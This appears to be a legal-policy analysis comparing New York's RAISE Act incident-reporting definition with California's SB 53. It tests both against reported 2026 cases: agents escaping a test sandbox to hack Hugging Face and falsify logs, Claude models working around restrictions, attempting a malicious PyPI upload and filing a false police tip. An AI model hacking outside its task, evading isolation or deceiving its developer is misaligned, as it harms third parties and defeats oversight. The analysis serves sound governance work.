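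If the trader had told the agent to attack the factory and then gone home, the attack would no longer have been "other than at the request of a user". Under the June 2025 text, the developer would then have had to treat it as unauthorized use or as a critical failure of the controls that should have made the model refuse. Either category might have applied, but a reluctant developer could have disputed both. The enacted text is simpler here, although the developer could argue that giving the order was a meaningful human intervention.

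Each definition covers incidents that the other leaves out. Both cover the chlorine leak in its original form, but the stolen weights were reportable only under the June 2025 text, and the forklift accident is reportable only under the enacted one. New York could now receive a report about a broken leg and none about the sale of a dangerous model. "Narrowing" is therefore a fair description of the amendment's effect on early warnings, but not quite of the amendment as a whole.

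### The case for the narrower wording

The main appeal of an injury requirement is certainty. A developer with 72 hours to decide can tell much more easily whether anyone was hurt than whether the risk of a disaster has gone up. The trade associations that lobbied California made a similar argument about its employee protections, asking for a "brightline threshold" because researchers often disagree about "what actions constitute risk". They were not discussing incident reports, but the argument applies at least as well to a duty backed by fines of up to $3 million.

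The enacted text provides less certainty than this suggests, because it replaces a difficult judgement about risk with difficult judgements about causation and about what it means to lose control. It most clearly helps a company that suffers a theft and knows of no injury. That company can be confident that the weight clause does not yet apply, and so that it need not report the theft under that clause.

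A common standard is valuable for a different reason. In October 2025, before Hochul had decided on the bill, MultiState's *2026 Legislative Session Dates* (2025) suggested that bringing it closer to SB 53 would help answer accusations that states were creating a "patchwork" of AI laws. That was a sensible political argument for having the same definition, but it would have applied equally if California had kept its July wording and New York had copied that.

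A narrower definition should also produce fewer pointless reports. This argument is strongest for unauthorized use and failed controls, because people jailbreak popular models every day and even a careful company could struggle to decide which cases matter. It is weak for weight theft, because few companies train frontier models, and if thefts were frequent enough to overwhelm a state office with reports, the state would urgently need to know about them.

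Some supporters of limits also worry about trade secrets. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies feared broad whistleblower protections would expose their trade secrets. That concern is weaker for incident reports, which go to a government office and are exempt from New York's public-records law. When a company reports a theft, its most valuable secret has already been taken, and the report can be brief.

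### The case against it

Critics' basic objection is that reporting a stolen model is most useful before anyone uses it. *Designing escalation criteria* proposes three conditions that together justify a developer raising the alarm before harm occurs: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and the resulting harm.

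Weight theft clearly meets the last condition, because the developer knows that a copy was stolen while hospitals and police see the victims, and neither may know what the other knows. Time is also short, since a thief can make further copies within hours. Whether severe harm is likely depends on the model and the thief. For example, a rival company that steals a model to copy its design is unlikely to cause such harm. The paper's framework therefore supports a duty to report only dangerous thefts, which is close to what the June 2025 text required.

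New York's approach is not unusual. The same paper finds that the European Union's AI Act also requires harm for its four categories of serious incident, with a partial exception for violations of fundamental rights. Other specialists set a broader standard in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), whose criteria for incident reporting include explicit coverage of near misses, hazardous situations or precursors of major risks. New York could claim to meet that criterion because of the deception clause, even though the clause would not cover a stolen model, a failed filter or an agent that openly ignores its instructions.

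Two of California's four categories, weight compromise and loss of control, require injury or death to have occurred already. The San Francisco Public Press's criticism goes too far in counting the catastrophe clause as a third, because more than $1 billion in property damage can satisfy that clause with nobody hurt. The remaining category, the deception clause, covers only models that deceive their developers, and the developer needs evidence of increased risk. The clause is therefore both narrower and easier to meet than the article's description, in which an employee accurately predicts a catastrophe.

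A harder problem is that the enacted text gives companies a reason not to investigate thefts. A company that investigates what thieves did with its model may discover an injury and then have a duty to report, while one that only changes its passwords probably won't. The June 2025 text also rewarded poor records, but a confirmed theft of a dangerous model would usually have been enough evidence to require a report without further investigation.

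Drafters could have written a clear rule without requiring an injury. The enacted text already makes large developers publish the thresholds they use to decide whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk. A clause covering the theft of model weights, limited to models above their developer's own threshold, would have been about as easy to apply as the present one. It would have excluded minor cases, and the state would have learned of thefts while there was still time to act. Companies might have raised their thresholds to avoid reporting, and smaller developers, which don't have to publish thresholds, would have needed a different rule. But the public could have seen the higher thresholds in the published documents, while a theft that nobody has to report may stay hidden until someone is hurt.

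## What a qualifying incident obliges a developer to do

New York copied California's definition of a critical safety incident but only part of the duty that goes with it. A developer must report a qualifying incident within 72 hours in New York and within 15 days in California, and New York's reporting period can start earlier. The 72-hour deadline comes from the June 2025 text of the RAISE Act. Most of the rest of the duty, including a 24-hour rule for emergencies, comes from California's SB 53.

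The terms below are from the New York State Senate's copies of the June 2025 text and the enacted text, and from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

| | June 2025 text | Enacted text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers that have trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing for such models | Every frontier developer | Every frontier developer |
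| To whom | Attorney general and Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services | DIGIT | Office of Emergency Services |
| What starts the clock | Learning of the incident, or of facts supporting a reasonable belief that it occurred | Determining that the incident occurred, or learning facts supporting a reasonable belief that it did | Discovering the incident |
| Time allowed | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
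| Imminent danger to life | No special rule | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
| Contents | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description | The same, plus whether it involved internal use | As in the enacted text |
| Who may read it | The two offices; no exemption from public-records law | DIGIT and government bodies it shares the report with; exempt from public-records law | The office and officials it or the attorney general shares the report with; exempt from public-records law |
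| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations, plus court orders | $1 million, then $3 million; large developers only | $1 million per violation; large developers only |

### When the clock starts

In New York, the 72 hours begin when a developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or when it learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The second trigger matters more because a company that already knows such facts can't delay the deadline by putting off a determination, for instance by referring the question to a committee that meets once a month. The test also depends on the facts, not on what anyone at the company concluded from them, so executives who refuse to believe good evidence can still miss the deadline.

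The earlier trigger, reasonable belief, should govern. A developer could argue that the word "or" lets it choose between the triggers and wait for its own determination, but that reading would leave the reasonable-belief trigger with no purpose, and courts usually avoid making part of a law pointless. An early comparison of the two states' laws by Davis Wright Tremaine mentions only the determination, which could give a reader the wrong deadline.

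The Act doesn't specify who at the company has to learn the facts. If an engineer sees the evidence on Friday night and tells her manager on Monday, the company will want to count the reporting deadline from Monday. Courts often treat what employees learn in the course of their work as known to their employer, so it is safer to count from Friday.

California's 15-day deadline runs from "discovering the critical safety incident", but SB 53 doesn't define discovery. It could mean finding good evidence of the incident or confirming every part of the definition. Under the second reading, a developer whose weights were stolen would have to establish the theft, the injury and the connection between them before the 15 days began.

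Suppose the following happens in March 2027:

- Tuesday, March 2, 10 a.m.: A developer finds that an intruder has copied the weights of an unreleased model.
- Monday, March 15, 10 a.m.: A hospital sends the developer records of a cyberattack on its drug-dispensing machines, which made a patient seriously ill. The records contain odd phrases that only the stolen model is known to produce.
- Tuesday, March 16, 9 a.m.: The developer learns that the same attacker has entered a second hospital's machines.
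- Monday, March 22, 10 a.m.: Tests confirm that the attacker used the stolen model.

On March 2 the developer has nothing to report in either state, because nobody has been hurt. Once it receives the hospital's records, it reasonably believes that the theft has led to an injury, so its report to DIGIT is due by 10 a.m. on Thursday, March 18, four days before the tests are finished. California's deadline is March 30 if the developer discovered the incident when the records arrived, or April 6 if it discovered it only when the tests confirmed the link. The danger to the second hospital's patients also triggers the 24-hour rule, so the developer should alert the police or another suitable authority by 9 a.m. on March 17.

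Under the June 2025 text, the developer would have had to report the theft by March 5, ten days before it heard about the patient, if the theft was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. If the hospital had taken until September to connect the attack with the model, New York's deadline would still have been only 12 days before California's, but the amended law's injury requirement would have left the state without a report of the theft for six months.

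### Emergencies

The amendment added a 24-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents that put people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The 24 hours begin when the developer "discovers" the danger, and within that time it must tell the police, a public safety agency or another authority suited to the incident. The developer has longer to tell DIGIT, the office that administers the Act, so the police may know two days before DIGIT does.

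The 24-hour duty has a stricter trigger than the ordinary deadline, which is odd because it is the more urgent of the two. On March 16 the developer in the example reasonably believed that the stolen model was involved but had not confirmed it. It already had to report to DIGIT by March 18, but it could argue that it had not "discovered" a critical safety incident and so had no 24-hour duty, although a sensible company would call the police anyway.

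The definition of a critical safety incident leaves a larger gap in the 24-hour rule. Suppose the thief had written to the developer on March 2, threatening to attack a water treatment plant that night. The danger would have been imminent, but the rule would not have applied, because the theft had not yet injured anyone and so was not a critical safety incident. The rule is likely to apply before anyone is hurt only when the incident involves a deceptive model.

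A developer might also argue, though weakly, that calling the police replaces the report to DIGIT because the ordinary reporting duty is "subject to" the 24-hour rule. The Act requires DIGIT to review developers' incident reports and summarize them every year, which it could not do if the most urgent ones went only to the police.

### Every developer must report, but only large ones risk a fine

The enacted text extends the reporting duty to companies that the June 2025 text left out. The duty applies to frontier developers regardless of annual revenue, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains, and no longer depends on whether they have spent $100 million on computing.

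A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, but an incident during that first training run may not be reportable. The incident must concern a "frontier model", meaning one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and a partly trained model may not have reached that figure. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold, in a sentence that New York left out.

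The civil penalty for failing to report applies only to large frontier developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue). A start-up with $3 billion from investors and $40 million in sales has the same duty to report but does not face this penalty. DIGIT may not know the start-up exists, because only large developers have to file a disclosure statement. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* describes this statement, which gives the office three contacts at each company. Large developers also share the office's running costs.

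California has the same exemption from penalties, and its Legislature said it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". That is a better reason for excusing small companies from writing long safety frameworks than for excusing them from penalties over a report that may be only a paragraph long. A company's revenue is also a poor guide to how dangerous its models are.

New York's attorney general may also be able to sue a small developer under a general state law against repeated or persistent illegality in business, because the RAISE Act leaves existing remedies in place. But a single missed report might not count as repeated illegality, so the threat is weak.

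The penalties for large developers are modest too. For a company with revenue just over $500 million, the maximum for a first violation is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue, compared with 2 percent under the June 2025 text. The June text also let the attorney general ask a court to order compliance, while the enacted penalty section provides only for monetary penalties. A company that fails to file its disclosure statement can owe $1,000 for each day of delay, but the maximum for a missed incident report does not increase with the length of the delay. A court could still treat a long delay as a more severe violation.

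Penalizing a developer for failing to report also depends on someone noticing that the report is missing. The attorney general brings the penalty cases but no longer receives reports directly. DIGIT must "consider" forwarding reports to the attorney general but may decide not to.

Information about an unreported incident is most likely to come from someone who works at the company. In September 2026, Attorney General Letitia James encouraged workers at AI companies to report dangerous activity confidentially (Fearn, 2026, *New York Attorney General Urges AI Whistleblowers to Come Forward*). James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17, EconoTimes reported. Because the RAISE Act lacks SB 53's protections for employees who report dangers, workers in New York must rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which covers violations of law and substantial, specific dangers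 to public health or safety.

### Internal use

Both states require a report to state whether the incident was "associated with internal use of a frontier model". The June 2025 text had no such requirement. Narayan (2026) points out in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that companies often run more advanced models internally than they offer the public, sometimes with fewer safeguards. If most incidents come from in-house models, the state will want to know, because testing a model just before its public release would come too late to prevent them.

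Neither law defines internal use. A model that writes its developer's software is clearly in internal use. A model that the developer's staff are testing probably is too, because both laws define deployment as making a model available to outsiders. A model that an outside laboratory tests on the developer's behalf is harder to classify, because the laws exclude such testing from deployment but do not define it as internal use.

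Large developers must regularly send summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. In California, a developer can switch to another reasonable schedule by writing to the state, but in New York, DIGIT has to agree to the new schedule. The office could therefore turn down a company that wanted to send a summary every two years.

Large developers must describe in their published frameworks how they assess the risk from their in-house models, and they face penalties if they don't follow those frameworks. So a company can't quietly stop making assessments to avoid having to summarize them, but it has a lot of freedom over how often it makes them and how much detail it gives.

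These summaries will cover only a small share of the incidents that the amended definition leaves out. If a gang steals a model's weights, the danger comes from the gang's use of the model, not the developer's, so an assessment of internal use need not mention the theft. The same is true if a public chatbot's filter on pathogen questions fails for two days. The summaries are most likely to reveal a model's misbehavior inside the company. If an in-house agent openly ignores its instructions and breaks into a restricted system, nobody is hurt and the developer isn't deceived, so the event is not a critical safety incident, but it could change the company's view of the risk and so appear in the next summary.

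Even then, the state may learn of the event late. If the agent broke into the system on April 2 and the next summary was due on June 30, DIGIT would learn of it 89 days later, compared with three days under the June 2025 text if the event met the evidence-of-risk test. The developer might also describe it in a single sentence about "minor control failures". The Act's ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk limits this somewhat, but a brief summary can be accurate and still omit details an investigator would want.

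The summaries are better than incident reports at showing gradual change. If a company's agents became a little better at avoiding its monitoring every month, without any single episode standing out, a series of quarterly assessments could show the trend. A reporting duty based on incidents would not reliably catch it, and the June 2025 text required no regular reports to the state that would have.

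California has had both kinds of report since its law took effect in January 2026. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Ziosi et al., 2026), says the state still needs to ensure that the government receives sufficient information on serious incidents. That suggests the summaries have not made up for California's narrow definition of an incident, and New York's summaries are much the same.

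### Who sees the reports

California already has a secure online portal for incident reports and internal-use summaries, open to both developers and the public, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. New York's Act requires DIGIT to set up a similar channel for incidents and a confidential one for summaries. DIGIT is a very new office, and Governor Hochul announced its first full-time hire in September 2026, according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*.

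DIGIT must review every incident report from a developer and may review those from the public. The reporting section does not require DIGIT to investigate or the developer to answer questions. A developer that learns more after its first report "may" file an amended one, so in the hospital example, the company could send a short account on March 18 and never tell the state what its tests showed on March 22. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI governance research group GovAI, argues that existing systems do not reliably ensure independent investigation. DIGIT could use its power to make rules to ask developers for more.

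DIGIT can share reports and summaries with other government bodies. Before sharing incident reports, it "may consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, whereas California officials must "strongly consider" them. Narayan argues that New York needs no new law to pass confidential reports to other states over a platform that financial regulators already use.

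The public will not see individual reports because the enacted text exempts them from New York's Freedom of Information Law, which normally lets anyone request a state agency's documents. Under the June 2025 text, a journalist could have requested a report, and the state could have withheld it only under the law's general exceptions, such as those for trade secrets and for records that could endanger someone's life or safety. The exemption gives companies more reason to be candid, but it also means that people living near a dangerous incident may never learn of it from the state. It does not cover lawsuits, so an injured person who sued could still ask a court to order the developer to hand over its copy of the report.

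The exemption for internal-use summaries may contain a drafting error. It refers to reports of assessments "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", but the duty to send summaries is in section 1422. California's version, in SB 53, cites the section that contains the duty, so New York seems to have moved the duty without updating the reference. Someone who wanted the summaries could argue that the exemption does not cover them. The state could answer that section 1421 governs the assessments themselves, since it requires developers to describe how they carry them out. The state would probably win, and the trade-secret exception would protect much of the material anyway.

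### The annual report

Starting January 1, 2028, DIGIT must send an anonymized annual report on incidents to the governor, the leaders of both parties in each house and the senior members of two technology committees. The Act does not require DIGIT to publish the report. California's equivalent starts a year earlier, on January 1, 2027, the same day New York's duty to report incidents takes effect.

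DIGIT will have difficulty keeping developers anonymous in its report, because only a few companies train frontier models. If the report described an incident in which a warehouse robot broke a worker's leg, readers could probably identify the developer from the news. DIGIT could avoid this by giving only the number of incidents in each category, but legislators would learn very little from "one loss of control". The office also has to leave out anything that would compromise public safety, national security, or a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity.

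A report that listed no incidents could mean that the models had behaved well, or that alarming events had occurred without injuring anyone. But the Act lets DIGIT include any other information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so the office could describe thefts or failed safeguards it had learned about in other ways.

New York's report must also include any changes to the Act that DIGIT recommends, which could include changes to the incident definition. SB 53 has no such requirement for its incident report. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology is to recommend updates each year to three definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers, but "critical safety incident" is not one of them.

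## July to October 2026: real incidents tested against both definitions

No New York reporting duty applied to the AI incidents that companies disclosed between July and October 2026. S8828 had repealed the June 2025 text in March, and the enacted text does not take effect until January 1, 2027, so testing these incidents against either text is hypothetical. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, uses the same definition as the enacted text. OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies involved, are both based in San Francisco, so whether the incidents met that definition under California law was not a hypothetical question.

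### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using exercises in an isolated environment with no direct internet access. It had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, to measure their full ability. Some of the models got onto the internet anyway, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to look for them. OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution".

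Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, also took part. The main dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026):

- Late May: An OpenAI team notices an agent exchanging messages with other agents and using the internet without permission.
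- July 5: OpenAI opens a security incident after agents overload an internal service. It fixes the weaknesses it has found and resumes testing.
- July 9 to 13: The agents reach outside services and break into Hugging Face.
- July 16: Hugging Face, which has detected and stopped the intrusion, discloses it without knowing whose model was responsible.
- July 19: A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents. The next day it connects them to the break-in.
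- July 21: OpenAI discloses its involvement.
- August 26: OpenAI publishes a full account. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, publish their own investigation of the models' behavior.

The agents carried out about 17,600 hacking actions in four days, according to a Politico article quoted in a California State Assembly background paper for a hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). They gained full control of at least one Hugging Face server, read some internal datasets and took several credentials. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also copied private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models. Nobody was hurt, and the financial damage was limited.

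Hugging Face noticed the attack several days before OpenAI learned that its model had caused harm. During that time, Hugging Face did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI says its system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but that system was not running during these tests.

### The attack under the June 2025 text

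The June 2025 text would almost certainly have required a report. The attack fell far short of critical harm, so it would have been reportable only if it was one of the four listed events and met the evidence-of-risk test.

- Autonomous behavior: Yes. OpenAI had asked the models to attack test software, not another company. One agent noted the difference in its reasoning, writing that the task "asks exploit target, not external HF".
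- Weight compromise: No. The agents reached a research cluster inside OpenAI, but nothing in the company's account indicates that they opened or copied a frontier model's weights.
- Failure of controls: Yes. Isolation from the internet was the main technical control on the test, and it failed.
- Unauthorized use: Probably not. OpenAI's staff had permission to run the models. An agent that recruits other agents for its own purposes is arguably using a frontier model without permission, but the drafters surely had people in mind.

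OpenAI could have disputed the first answer by arguing that everything the agents did served a goal it had set. That argument would be hard to reconcile with its own account, in which it warns that capable agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". Even if the argument had succeeded, the failure of controls would have been enough to count as a safety incident.

The evidence was easy to demonstrate because Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events. It also pointed toward critical harm. One way a model can cause critical harm is by committing a serious crime with no meaningful human intervention, and the agents had done something very like that on a small scale. In KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, thought the same intrusion by a foreign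 state would probably violate the federal computer-crime law. The June 2025 text refers instead to New York's penal law, which also makes breaking into computers a crime.

Whether the risk had "increased" depends on the baseline. Measured against what OpenAI had believed, the risk had gone up, because OpenAI wrote in its July post that the incident implies that "these theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings". That statement makes it difficult for the company to argue that the attack revealed nothing new, even though it already knew from earlier tests that its models were good at hacking.

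OpenAI's best defense would have been that the test was unusual. After the incident, it built a test of how often a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure, and found that the instructions and software used with its models in ChatGPT could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. That result is reassuring about ChatGPT, but critical harm includes harm from a developer's own "use" of a model, and OpenAI had been using these models without those protections.

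Scott Wiener, who sponsored SB 1047, told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that he believed his vetoed bill would have covered the incident. The June 2025 text took its list of events from that bill. Wiener mentioned several ways the bill could have applied, so his remark only partly supports this reading of the list.

#### The warning in May

A duty to report the July attack would not have made it public much sooner. If the 72 hours began when OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face on July 20, the report would have been due on July 23, two days after the company disclosed the attack.

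In late May, an agent reached the internet despite OpenAI's restrictions, which was both unrequested behavior and a failure of controls. If this was also demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, OpenAI would have had to tell the state by about the end of May, roughly six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

This is unclear. A single agent fetching a web page it should not have is weak evidence of a coming billion-dollar cyberattack, but an agent that gets around its isolation and tells other agents how to do the same is much stronger evidence. OpenAI says it had not yet understood the wider implications, and that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know how much the agents had been communicating. The test in the June 2025 text was based on the facts the developer had learned, so failing to report them to leaders would have been a poor excuse. But the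 team that saw the activity may not have had all the facts either.

An earlier report might not have prevented the attack. It could have been only one paragraph long, and the offices receiving it would have had to recognize its importance when OpenAI's own managers had not.

### The attack under the current wording

The clauses on weight compromise and loss of control do not apply because nobody was hurt, although OpenAI did lose control of its agents in the ordinary sense. The company calls the attack a "warning shot" about loss-of-control incidents.

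The catastrophe clause does not apply on its natural reading, because the harm was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion. A broader reading would let smaller harm count, but the state would still have to show that the break-in itself carried a foreseeable risk of catastrophic harm. That would be hard to show because the agents were looking for the answers to a test.

The deception clause is the only one with a real chance of applying, because it requires evidence of increased risk instead of harm.

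#### Conflicting answers

Most public accounts say the attack fell outside California's law. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* says so, citing Politico. At the Assembly hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require reports of "every cybersecurity incident" at an AI company.

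The later statement is true, since a payroll theft at an AI company is clearly not reportable. But it does not settle whether an attack by the company's own models is reportable. Neither statement explains how the office applied the deception clause.

Some other accounts omit that clause, the only one that might cover the attack. KQED describes the law as covering only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. The California State Assembly paper likewise mentions only death, bodily injury and more than $1 billion in damages. Anyone relying on those summaries would conclude that the attack was not reportable.

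Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary from the Institute for Law and AI, applied the clause and found the answer "far from clear". They thought the models might have deceived OpenAI, but might also have simply used every available means to solve the task. They considered the exception for tests arguably no obstacle. They thought the hardest condition to meet was materially increased catastrophic risk, because most improvements to AI models make them more dangerous to some degree, and this attack fell far short of mass injury or enormous losses.

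#### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside the companies knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The METR investigation's report came out in late August and, according to Mission Local, found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Snow had told the Assembly about two weeks earlier that the attack was not reportable.

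Faking a log is a deceptive technique in the ordinary sense. The clause also requires that the model use the technique against the developer to subvert controls or monitoring, so much depends on why the agents did it. If they wanted to hide the attack from OpenAI's security staff, they met this requirement. If they wanted to convince the test's automatic grader that they had solved an exercise properly, OpenAI could argue that this was cheating on a test and had nothing to do with its controls. The state could answer that the grader belonged to OpenAI, and that developers use test scores to decide which safeguards a model needs.

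The agents' messages to one another are weaker evidence. OpenAI describes agents leaving notes in places meant for other purposes, which broke the rules. The agents may have been trying to hide the notes, or they may have had no other way to communicate.

#### Did the deception show a greater risk of catastrophe?

Arnold and Llerena are right that the harm was small, but the clause concerns risk, and the enacted text counts both autonomous cyberattacks and evasion of control as routes to catastrophe. California's legislative findings, printed in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control" as sources of catastrophic risk. This attack involved hacking and loss of control. OpenAI locked away the research model and kept its largest planned training run of one kind on hold, which suggests that it,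 too, saw a material change.

OpenAI would have a better argument from the grammar. The model must use deceptive techniques "in a manner that demonstrates" the increased risk, so the deception has to show the danger, and the break-in alone is not enough. A few altered log entries might show little by themselves, but considered with an attack involving about 700 agents, they suggest that a large group of agents could hide a much more harmful operation. Considering the entries together with the attack seems better, because "manner" naturally includes what the model was doing when it deceived its developer.

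### How much turns on the evaluation exception

KQED reported that California's law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running". If so, the attack was not reportable, whatever the logs showed. But the law excludes only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", and "this behavior" most naturally means deceiving the developer to get around its controls. OpenAI designed its test to measure skill at hacking assigned targets and, as Arnold and Llerena note, apparently did not plan for an attack on a real company.

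The best argument for KQED's conclusion is that hacking routinely involves deception, such as using stolen passwords and covering one's tracks, so a company that tells a model to hack with its filters off has invited that deception. This might excuse a model for deceiving the test software, but it does not explain why the exception should cover deceiving OpenAI, which nobody had asked the model to do.

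Even if the test had been designed to elicit deception, the state could argue that the agents were "outside of the context of an evaluation" once they entered another company's servers. OpenAI could reply that the agents were still working on the test, since they went there to find its answers. The state's reading fits the purpose of the exception better, because the exception protects companies that deliberately provoke bad behavior under controlled conditions, and the conditions were no longer controlled.

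The exception probably does not cover deception during training. OpenAI says its agents began contacting one another and reaching the internet during training runs in May and June. But OpenAI limited the outside investigators to June 26 through July 13, Mission Local reports, so their findings are little help in determining whether the agents had also deceived the company in May.

Companies test their newest models for months before anyone outside can use them, often with fewer safeguards. If the exception covered every safety test, the deception clause would rarely apply during that period, even though the law calls for developers to say whether an incident involved internal use. One of California's findings gives some support to this broad reading, since it says that incident reporting allows monitoring of "post-deployment impacts". But that finding is a general statement of purpose, while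 the question about internal use is in the law itself.

Based on the evidence available by September, the attack was arguably reportable in California, and the case for reporting it was stronger than the emergency office suggested. The same would have been true in New York if the enacted text had been in force.

#### Deadlines and what a report would have added

New York's 72-hour deadline would have been hard to apply to a case like this, because the developer must first have grounds to believe that its model deceived it. OpenAI knew on July 20 that its models had broken into another company, but the outside investigators' finding about the logs came out more than five weeks later. A company that had not yet examined its logs could have said it had no reason to suspect deception. Arnold and Llerena object that the law makes reporting depend on facts that reporting is supposed to reveal,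 and the timing of this case supports their objection.

The findings in the enacted text show that New York's legislators wanted to hear about events like this attack. According to the New York State Senate copy, reporting lets the government monitor advanced capabilities that "may pose a threat to the public". Models that broke into a company on their own had such capabilities, whether or not they lied about it.

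A mandatory report can be a paragraph long, and in this case it would have given California less information than OpenAI made public. But one company's voluntary disclosure doesn't reveal incidents at companies that stay silent. KQED pointed out in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures. Mission Local later reported that Meta had disclosed one too, and that Reuters had connected OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents took over a German website.

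The regular summaries of risk from internal use might have filled part of the gap, since an assessment written after July could hardly have omitted the attack. But the summary might have arrived months after the first signs of trouble.

### Claude's break-ins at three organizations

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own hacking tests. The California State Assembly paper says the company found three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet because of a configuration mistake and gained access to other organizations' systems.

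In September, Anthropic reported that Claude had repeatedly ignored or misread evidence that it was on the real internet and pursued its task recklessly. Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which worked hard to get a malicious package onto PyPI, a public site that supplies most software written in Python.

These incidents were probably reportable under the June 2025 text. Anthropic could have disputed whether Claude's behavior was unrequested, since Claude had been asked to attack something, but the isolation had plainly failed. The attempted upload was good evidence of a greater risk of critical harm, because malicious code in a widely used package can spread to many computers. It was also evidence that a model might do real damage while its reasoning described the damage as simulated.

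Under the enacted text, the same facts are not a critical safety incident unless somebody was hurt. A malicious package deceives the people who download it, and a model that wrongly concludes it is in a simulation is mistaken, but neither deceives the developer. Mission Local also reports that SB 53 did not cover the Anthropic incidents. The faked logs therefore distinguish OpenAI's case. Under the deception test, a careless model can be further from coverage than a deceptive model that does less damage.

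### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, describing actions Claude had taken on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

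In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was treated as spam, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026), and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The tip would not have been reportable under either text. The June 2025 text covered unrequested behavior, but a bogus message on a public form is not evidence of a greater risk of 100 deaths. The enacted text did not cover the tip because nobody was injured and Claude had deceived the police, not Anthropic. Haiku models are also Anthropic's smallest, so this one may not have passed the 10^26 threshold for a frontier model.

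Neither law would have addressed the police's complaint. The deadlines start when a developer learns of an incident, not when it happens, and the ordinary report goes to a state office, which does not have to tell the affected organization.

The other website actions are harder to classify under the June 2025 text. A model that works around one restriction to finish an office task resembles the agent that borrows a colleague's password. Several such cases on government sites might show that the model generally treats restrictions as obstacles, which would matter a great deal if it later had access to something dangerous. Anthropic could have answered that the actions were trivial and that the model's abilities had not changed. Under the enacted text, a workaround counts only if the model deceived Anthropic and thereby showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

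### The research model behind OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company described the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

The event fits the June 2025 list as a failure of controls, and probably as unrequested behavior too. Whether it showed an increased risk is a close question. OpenAI had known since July that its models could get onto the internet, so it could have argued that another case, with limited access, added no new information. But it had strengthened its safeguards since then, and the event showed that the stronger safeguards could fail too, so reporting it is the better answer. The pause in training is weaker evidence than it seems, because a cautious company might stop training while it finds out whether anything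 serious has happened.

Under the enacted text, OpenAI would not have had to report the event on the facts it made public, even though the event stopped the company's most important work for 11 days. It would not have been a critical safety incident, because limited internet access is not an injury. If the model had hidden its access from OpenAI, the deception clause might have applied, and the evaluation exception would not have covered that deception if it happened during training.

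### The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

In October, researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* (2026). Anthropic said the intrusion had exposed some customer contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations.

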